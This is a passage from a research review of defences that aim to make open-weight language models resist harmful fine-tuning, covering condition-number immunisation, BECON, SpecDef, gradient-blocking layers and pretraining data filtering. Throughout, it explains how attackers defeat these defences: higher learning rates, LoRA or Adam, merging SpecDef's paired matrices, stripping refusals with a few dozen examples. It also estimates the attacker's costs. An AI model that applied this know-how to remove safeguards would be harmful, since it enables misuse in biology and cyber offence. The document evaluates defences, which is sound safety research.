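$$w' = w + \alpha(1-wv)\,v, \qquad v' = v + \alpha(1-wv)\,w$$

Suppose the defender releases the model with $w = v = 0.01$. The loss is almost flat there, with a gradient of length 0.014. While the skill $wv$ is close to zero, each step of size 0.1 multiplies both weights by about 1.1. After 20 steps the skill is only 0.0045 and the loss has fallen by less than 1%, so a defender who simulated 20 steps would think the attack had failed. But the skill passes 0.5 after 48 steps and reaches about 0.93 after 60.

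A defender could make the start flatter by releasing the model with $w = v = 0.001$. The weights then need about

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1+\alpha)} = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.1} \approx 24$$

extra steps to grow tenfold, and the skill passes 0.5 after about 72 steps. The gradient at the start is ten times smaller, but the attacker needs only half as many steps again. Delaying the attack by 1,000 steps would require a start about $10^{41}$ times closer to zero, which computers cannot represent accurately in 32-bit arithmetic.

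The attacker can also shorten the delay by taking larger steps.

| Attacker's step size | Growth per step near zero | Extra steps from a start ten times closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Adam would remove almost all of the delay in this model. Its first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, however small the gradient, so at a learning rate of 0.1 one step takes both weights from 0.01 to 0.11. In a real network, random differences between batches also affect Adam's steps, and a weak harmful gradient can still slow Adam down.

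The toy model shows that a short attack can fail even if the defence only delays harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it permanently. It can't predict how long that delay will last in a language model.

Rosati and colleagues measured such delays in Llama-3.1-8B models by counting the steps an attacker needed to reach 60% on the WMDP biology questions, averaged over three seeds.

| Learning rate | Undefended | Sharpness-aware unlearning | TAR |
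|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | not reached in 510 | not reached in 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 73 | 126 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 43 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 63 | 66 |

Except at the lowest learning rate, TAR made the attack take three to seven times as long. This is partly because the undefended model started with a higher score, 48% before the attack compared with 29% for the TAR model. Raising the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.00001 nearly halved TAR's delay, much as doubling the step size does in the toy model. A further increase to 0.00003 did not help the attacker.

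### Making gradient descent slow

Some defences try to create a delay directly, by shaping the harmful loss so that gradient descent converges slowly. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, use the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the Hessian. A high value means that the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. The attacker has to choose a step size that suits the steepest direction, and then makes little progress along the shallowest. For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction, a standard result for a suitable constant step size is

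$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

where $w^*$ is the best solution and $w_t$ the attacker's weights after $t$ steps. After 100 steps the right-hand side has fallen by more than 99.99% if $\kappa$ is 10, but by only about 10% if $\kappa$ is 1,000.

The theory covers only a model that turns inputs into features with a single matrix $\theta$, and an attacker who leaves $\theta$ fixed and trains a linear model on top with a squared-error loss. If $K$ is the covariance matrix of the attacker's inputs, the Hessian of this loss is $\theta^\top K \theta$. The defender looks for a $\theta$ that makes the Hessian's condition number high for the harmful task and low for the desired one. This is impossible if the data for both tasks have the same main directions in the same order. Zheng and colleagues prove that one of their two training terms raises the harmful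 task's condition number and the other lowers the desired task's, if the steps are small enough and the relevant singular values are unique. They acknowledge that the proof treats the terms separately, whereas real training combines them with each other and with the task loss.

In a test on house prices, the method raised the condition number 19-fold for the blocked task and lowered it 19-fold for the desired one. The researchers also tried to stop image classifiers, to which the theory doesn't apply, from learning to recognise car models. In a vision transformer, the condition number for that task rose 7.9-fold, and accuracy on the original task rose by one point. In a smaller network, the condition number rose only 2.4-fold, and accuracy on the original task fell by almost six points. The researchers did not test any language models.

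In the linear case, the defence also removes no information as long as $\theta$ is invertible, so the best harmful solution is as good as before. An attacker can compute it without gradient descent, using the ordinary least-squares formula, or rescale the features until the condition number is 1.

### Adding flatness to the condition number

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the formula gives only an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance, so real progress can be much faster. For example, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1000a^2 + b^2)$ has a condition number of 1,000, but from $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, one gradient descent step with a step size of 0.001 reaches the minimum.

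They therefore prove a lower limit on the attacker's remaining loss. For a small enough learning rate $\eta$, and with $L^*$ the lowest possible loss,

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) - L^* \;\ge\; \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t+1}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}\eta}{2}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t-i}\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the Hessian. The limit stays high if the condition number is large and the gradients are small, so a defender should aim for both.

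The proof assumes gradient descent on the whole dataset and a loss that curves upwards everywhere. Even the toy model breaks the second assumption, because its loss curves downwards near the origin. The sum also includes the gradients along the attacker's whole path, but a defender can flatten the loss only around the released weights. In the toy model the gradient starts small and then grows, and once it has grown the lower limit would give no protection.

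BECON, the resulting method, adds two terms to ordinary safety training. The first is Booster's penalty on the drop in harmful loss after one step, with extra weight on the examples whose loss changes most. The second splits a harmful batch into smaller ones, then lowers the smallest of their gradients and raises the largest, as a way to increase the condition number with little computation. Raising the largest gradient partly works against the first term, but the combination did best in tests. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was school mathematics, the rate of harmful answers was 23.9% with neither term, 10.4% with only the first, 20.1% with only the second and 3.7% with both.

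BECON also protected unlearning against short attacks. After three epochs of relearning, a Zephyr model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed at 26%, compared with 51% for a model with unlearning alone. In the longer attacks on refusals, BECON's early advantage had mostly disappeared after 50 epochs. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 also weakened the defence, increasing harmful answers from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

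### Spectral deformation

In 2025, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, proposed making training so slow and unstable that it could not succeed on any task. Their 2026 paper on the limits of this approach develops a version called SpecDef, which needs no harmful data and no simulated attack:

1. Select a few weight matrices, and find the directions in which each one stretches its input most.
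2. Multiply the stretching in those directions by a large factor $\alpha$, such as 10,000.
3. Insert a second matrix beside each one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

With $\alpha$ at 10,000, SpecDef replaces a layer that multiplies its input by 2 with one layer that multiplies by 20,000 and another that multiplies by 0.0001, so the model's outputs stay the same. If Adam changes the original 2 by 0.00001, the output for an input of 1 also changes by 0.00001. If Adam changes the 0.0001 by the same amount, the output changes by 0.2. To compensate, the attacker would have to reduce the learning rate 20,000-fold, to 0.0000000005. An ordinary weight of about 0.02 elsewhere in the model would then stop changing, because the update would be smaller than the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic.

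Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging a weight matrix in this way can make the largest curvature of the loss arbitrarily high if the surrounding matrices are suitably aligned. Standard results link high curvature to slow convergence. These are worst-case results, so the objection to the condition-number formula also applies to them. Small factors sometimes helped the attacker. In one harmful fine-tuning test with a factor of 1,000, the attack succeeded or broke down after 33 steps on average, instead of 293, and left the models just as harmful.

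Large factors worked much better. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, relearning attacks on an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B broke the model within about ten steps at almost every learning rate tested, and its WMDP biology score stayed near or below chance. Attacks using optimisers that adapt to curvature also failed when the factor was high enough. Before any attack, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with a factor of a billion.

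SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights. Some developers may accept this. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues argue in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that concern about unauthorised changes can outweigh the benefits of letting people modify a model.

Anyone who knows about the lock can easily remove it by multiplying the paired matrices together, which restores the original layer. A defender could try to disguise the pairs, but Rosati and colleagues prove that a more general attack would still work. An attacker can spread a layer's stretching over $k$ layers, which reduces a factor of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$ per layer. When one layer had a factor of a billion, adding three layers reduced the factor to about 180 per layer, and the relearning attack then succeeded in 30 steps. When SpecDef covered every layer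 of a small 360-million-parameter model, undoing a factor of 100,000 made the deformed model about four times as large, and undoing a factor of ten million made it about ten times as large.

The defender can multiply $\alpha$ by 100 with almost no effort, but this increases the attacker's effort only modestly, as in the toy model. Under common assumptions about the inputs and the network's non-linear parts, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so the attack applies to every defence that relies on curvature in this way. The researchers extend the conclusion to any defence that works by maximising the attacker's training time. This goes further than the proof, which covers only changes that leave the model's outputs the same and so excludes, for example, removing knowledge.

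They recommend the approach for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally weakening a model's refusals, and not for stopping determined attackers.

### Blocking the gradient

In the toy model, a start at exactly $w = v = 0$ would have a gradient of zero, and gradient descent would never move. *Gradient Immunity* describes a defence that aims for this result on harmful examples while letting a model learn from others. It adds a fixed layer after the last transformer layer, which changes each internal vector $h$ to

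$$O(h) = (h W h^\top)\, h$$

The bracketed term is a single number, so the layer only rescales $h$, and a second fixed layer restores its original length. The defender builds $W$ from directions that are absent, or nearly absent, from the activations for known harmful examples, so $hW$ is close to zero for those examples. Every term of the layer's gradient contains $hW$, so almost no gradient reaches the earlier layers.

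In practice, the layer sets the gradient to zero whenever the ratio $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ falls below a threshold. Suppose $h$ has two coordinates and $W$ keeps only the second. A harmful example with $h = (3, 0.01)$ has a ratio of 0.003, while a harmless one with $h = (2, 1)$ has a ratio of 0.45. A threshold of 0.01 therefore blocks the gradient from the harmful example but not from the harmless one.

If the layer blocks every example in the attacker's dataset, the earlier layers receive no gradient, and training for longer makes no difference. This is a stronger guarantee than a delay, but it depends on the attacker leaving the layer in place. The developers call their setting "partially protected" open weights, and exclude attackers who delete, replace or bypass the layer. With ordinary open weights, an attacker can do any of these. The developers suggest merging the layer with neighbouring parts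 of the model to make removal harder, and describe their own attempt as preliminary.

The layer kept the attack success rate unchanged on two models and three datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed at 1%, compared with 74% after an attack on the undefended model. But the developers attacked the models with examples they had already used to build the layer or set its threshold, so the result was almost guaranteed. On BeaverTails, a threshold strict enough to block all harmful examples also blocked 21% of harmless ones on Qwen3-14B and 31% on Llama-3.1-8B.

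The method can also handle only a limited number of harmful examples. Directions with exactly zero overlap existed for at most 91 harmful examples, and for only 13 in the worst case. With a threshold that blocked 95% of harmful examples, an approximate version let all harmless examples through when built from about 200 harmful ones, but just over 60% when built from 500. Attackers with thousands of examples would probably have some that the layer doesn't block.

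Those examples could undo the protection for the rest. Their gradients change the earlier layers, which changes the activations that the threshold depends on. In a test with training data unlike the examples used to set the threshold, the layer still blocked every harmful example at a learning rate of 0.00004, although the share of harmless examples it let through fell from 79% to 59%. At 0.0003 it quickly began letting harmful examples through, and by the end of the run it blocked none.

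## Comparison with filtering training data, and the part these defences play in releasing models

The defences described so far start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material and try to stop an attacker from recovering it. A developer can instead leave the material out of the pretraining data. Harmful fine-tuning then has to teach the model something new, so how long the attack takes depends on how much the model has to learn, not on the shape of the loss around the released weights.

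### Filtering before pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about hazardous biology. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
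2. A small classifier checked the flagged documents and removed those it rated as hazardous.

Over 90% of documents passed the first stage and needed no further check, so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining data, which must have included plenty of harmless biology. They found no clear loss of ability outside biology with either filter, whereas TAR's biology version lost nearly a fifth of its MMLU score.

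The standard WMDP biology test is a poor way to check that a model lacks knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance.

The attacks fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Two used full-parameter fine-tuning and two used LoRA. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with existing defences applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking (called representation rerouting earlier in this report).

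Ten thousand steps is twenty times what TAR's developers now claim it withstands, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR themselves, because training it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and it had done badly in other teams' tests. Their own evidence is also limited. The models had no instruction training and were weaker than other open models of their size, and the four attack runs all used the same learning rate. Changing the learning rate broke several of the defences described earlier, so a wider search might also find a faster attack on filtered models.

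Results from other models are mixed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. For the largest models tested, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents slowed learning of the unwanted subject 7,000-fold, measured in compute. That figure describes pretraining, not the work an attacker has to do afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that one version of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss and that filtering has failed for narrow scientific topics.

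The least encouraging result comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored the lost performance. Restoring the larger models cost more, but even the largest took only about $80 of processor time.

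### Knowledge and refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate how dangerous a model is by multiplying two measurements:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{WMDP accuracy} \times \text{share of harmful requests answered}$$

Refusal training lowers the share of harmful requests a model answers, and filtering lowers its accuracy. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy and answers 5% of harmful requests, for a product of 0.035. If an attacker removes its refusals so that it answers 95%, the product rises to 0.665. The same attack on a filtered model with 25% accuracy would raise the product only to about 0.24, and even that overstates the danger because guessing alone would give 25% accuracy.

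Filtering does little for the second factor. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked another team's models, whose pretraining data had been filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which require no specialist knowledge. For harms that also require none, such as harassment, a developer who wants a built-in safeguard has to rely on refusals. Cybersecurity knowledge is also difficult to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

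Simulated-attack training can target either a model's refusals or its knowledge. PATCHER and TAR's refusal version are meant to keep refusals in place, while TAR's knowledge versions serve the same purpose as filtering. For knowledge, the evidence favours filtering, since training on harmless biology text restored much of what TAR had suppressed. The comparison is imperfect because the harmless text used on the filtered models was general rather than about biology.

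A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An attacker could supply such text through a search tool, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with that tool could also read the text directly, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search better than novices, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be worse at finding the right text, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

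O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with later defences. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied abstracts, and more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to changes in their activations. It gave little, if any, extra protection against fine-tuning, and no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. One combination included latent adversarial training, which the researchers consider similar to TAR except in how it represents the attacker. They did not try training a filtered model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during pretraining.

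Filtering also requires a developer to choose the filter before pretraining, and the developer may discover a mistake only when the model is finished. Anthropic has tested an alternative called GRAM, which directs each dangerous subject into its own removable part of the network. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the remaining model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered one. A developer could then keep the complete model on its own servers and release a copy without the dangerous parts.

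### Claimed and confirmed resistance

According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the defences, the best result Casper's team knows of is resistance to several hundred steps. The difference in units exaggerates the gap, because each step uses a batch of examples. At a batch size of 16, 10,000 examples amount to 625 steps. However, TAR's developers counted in steps, and they reported resistance to thousands where other researchers found resistance to only hundreds.

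Even several hundred steps is optimistic if the attacker can choose the method, since fine-tuning with LoRA broke the biology version of TAR within 500 steps. Casper and colleagues add that defences that survive longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. The figure of 10,000 steps for filtering also comes from its own developers, and the filtering study and this review have the same first two authors.

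### What a few hundred steps cost an attacker

An attacker's total cost is roughly

$$C = D + n\,T\,c$$

where $D$ is the cost of data and expertise, $n$ the number of attempts, $T$ the steps in each attempt and $c$ the computing cost of one step. The filtering study's attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If that was the time for a single run, and a processor costs $3 an hour to rent, then $c$ is about one cent for a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

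| Steps per attempt | One attempt | Forty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $5 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $4,000 |

Larger models cost more to attack, but the cost is still small for a serious attacker. Casper and colleagues likewise say that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Undoing filtering in the protein models cost $80, which is close to the cost of a single 10,000-step attempt here, so the two results are closer than they sound.

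Data may be the larger expense. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Attackers face this obstacle only if the model lacks the knowledge, rather than just refusing to share it. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama models using just 51 harmful requests with answers. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run their own copy of a model may not need to train it, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources.

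A defence that withstands a few hundred fine-tuning steps adds a few dollars of computing to each attempt, plus the work of finding settings that succeed. Any loss of general ability affects everyone who uses the model, including the great majority who would never attack it. The defence can still be worthwhile if that loss is small and the main concern is people who won't persist, such as users who might weaken the model's refusals by accident.

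Using a defence that reduces a model's abilities as much as TAR does is much harder to justify, because a developer willing to accept that loss could release a smaller model instead. Dombrowski and colleagues measured Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones became more dangerous once their safeguards were removed. A smaller model has less ability for an attacker to recover, and choosing a better learning rate won't give it the abilities of a larger one.

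### How developers decide to release weights

In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues still knew of published fine-tuning attacks carried out before release for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked gpt-oss in cybersecurity, training it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. As in biology, the attacked model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. This argument for release is based on how capable the model is after an attacker removes its refusals, so it does not depend on tamper-resistant training.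 OpenAI had also reported filtering its training data for safety, but according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the filtering study, no developer had described its filter or measured its effect.

Thinking Machines, a US company that lets customers fine-tune models through its Tinker service, followed a similar approach with *Inkling* (2026), a 975-billion-parameter model released that July. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a worst-case fine-tuning study. The model card for *Inkling-NVFP4* mentions versions with suppressed refusals, which the testers used to estimate hidden dangerous abilities. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

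Comparing a new model's risk with that of existing models makes sense for a single release, because an attacker can already download the others. But every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no developer approved.

Thinking Machines is also studying whether data filtering or later training can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, which it calls an active research question. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, it offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on open-weight safety. Tamper-resistant training is one of the suggested topics, and a key test is how well it withstands attacks not used in training. Inkling's release, like that of gpt-oss, was based on tests of what the model could do rather than on tamper-resistant training.

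As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have relied on such training for a later release. Thinking Machines offered its next model with closed weights at first and planned to open them after outside safety testing (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* that the weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public in July even though British and American government testers had found that its safeguards failed to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

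Filtering has influenced releases more than meta-learning and adversarial training have. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for releasing a model's weights. Researchers at UK AISI also rate data curation as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The other is an audit with full access to the model, which measures risk but does not reduce it.

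DeepSeek's new policy could give developers a stronger reason to use tamper-resistant training. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk. In the highest tier, the company cannot publish weights without documented evidence of a sufficient margin below its red lines. It must also test candidates without the safeguards its online service adds. A tamper-resistant defence could contribute to that margin, but showing this would require a harder test in which testers fine-tune the model for harm.
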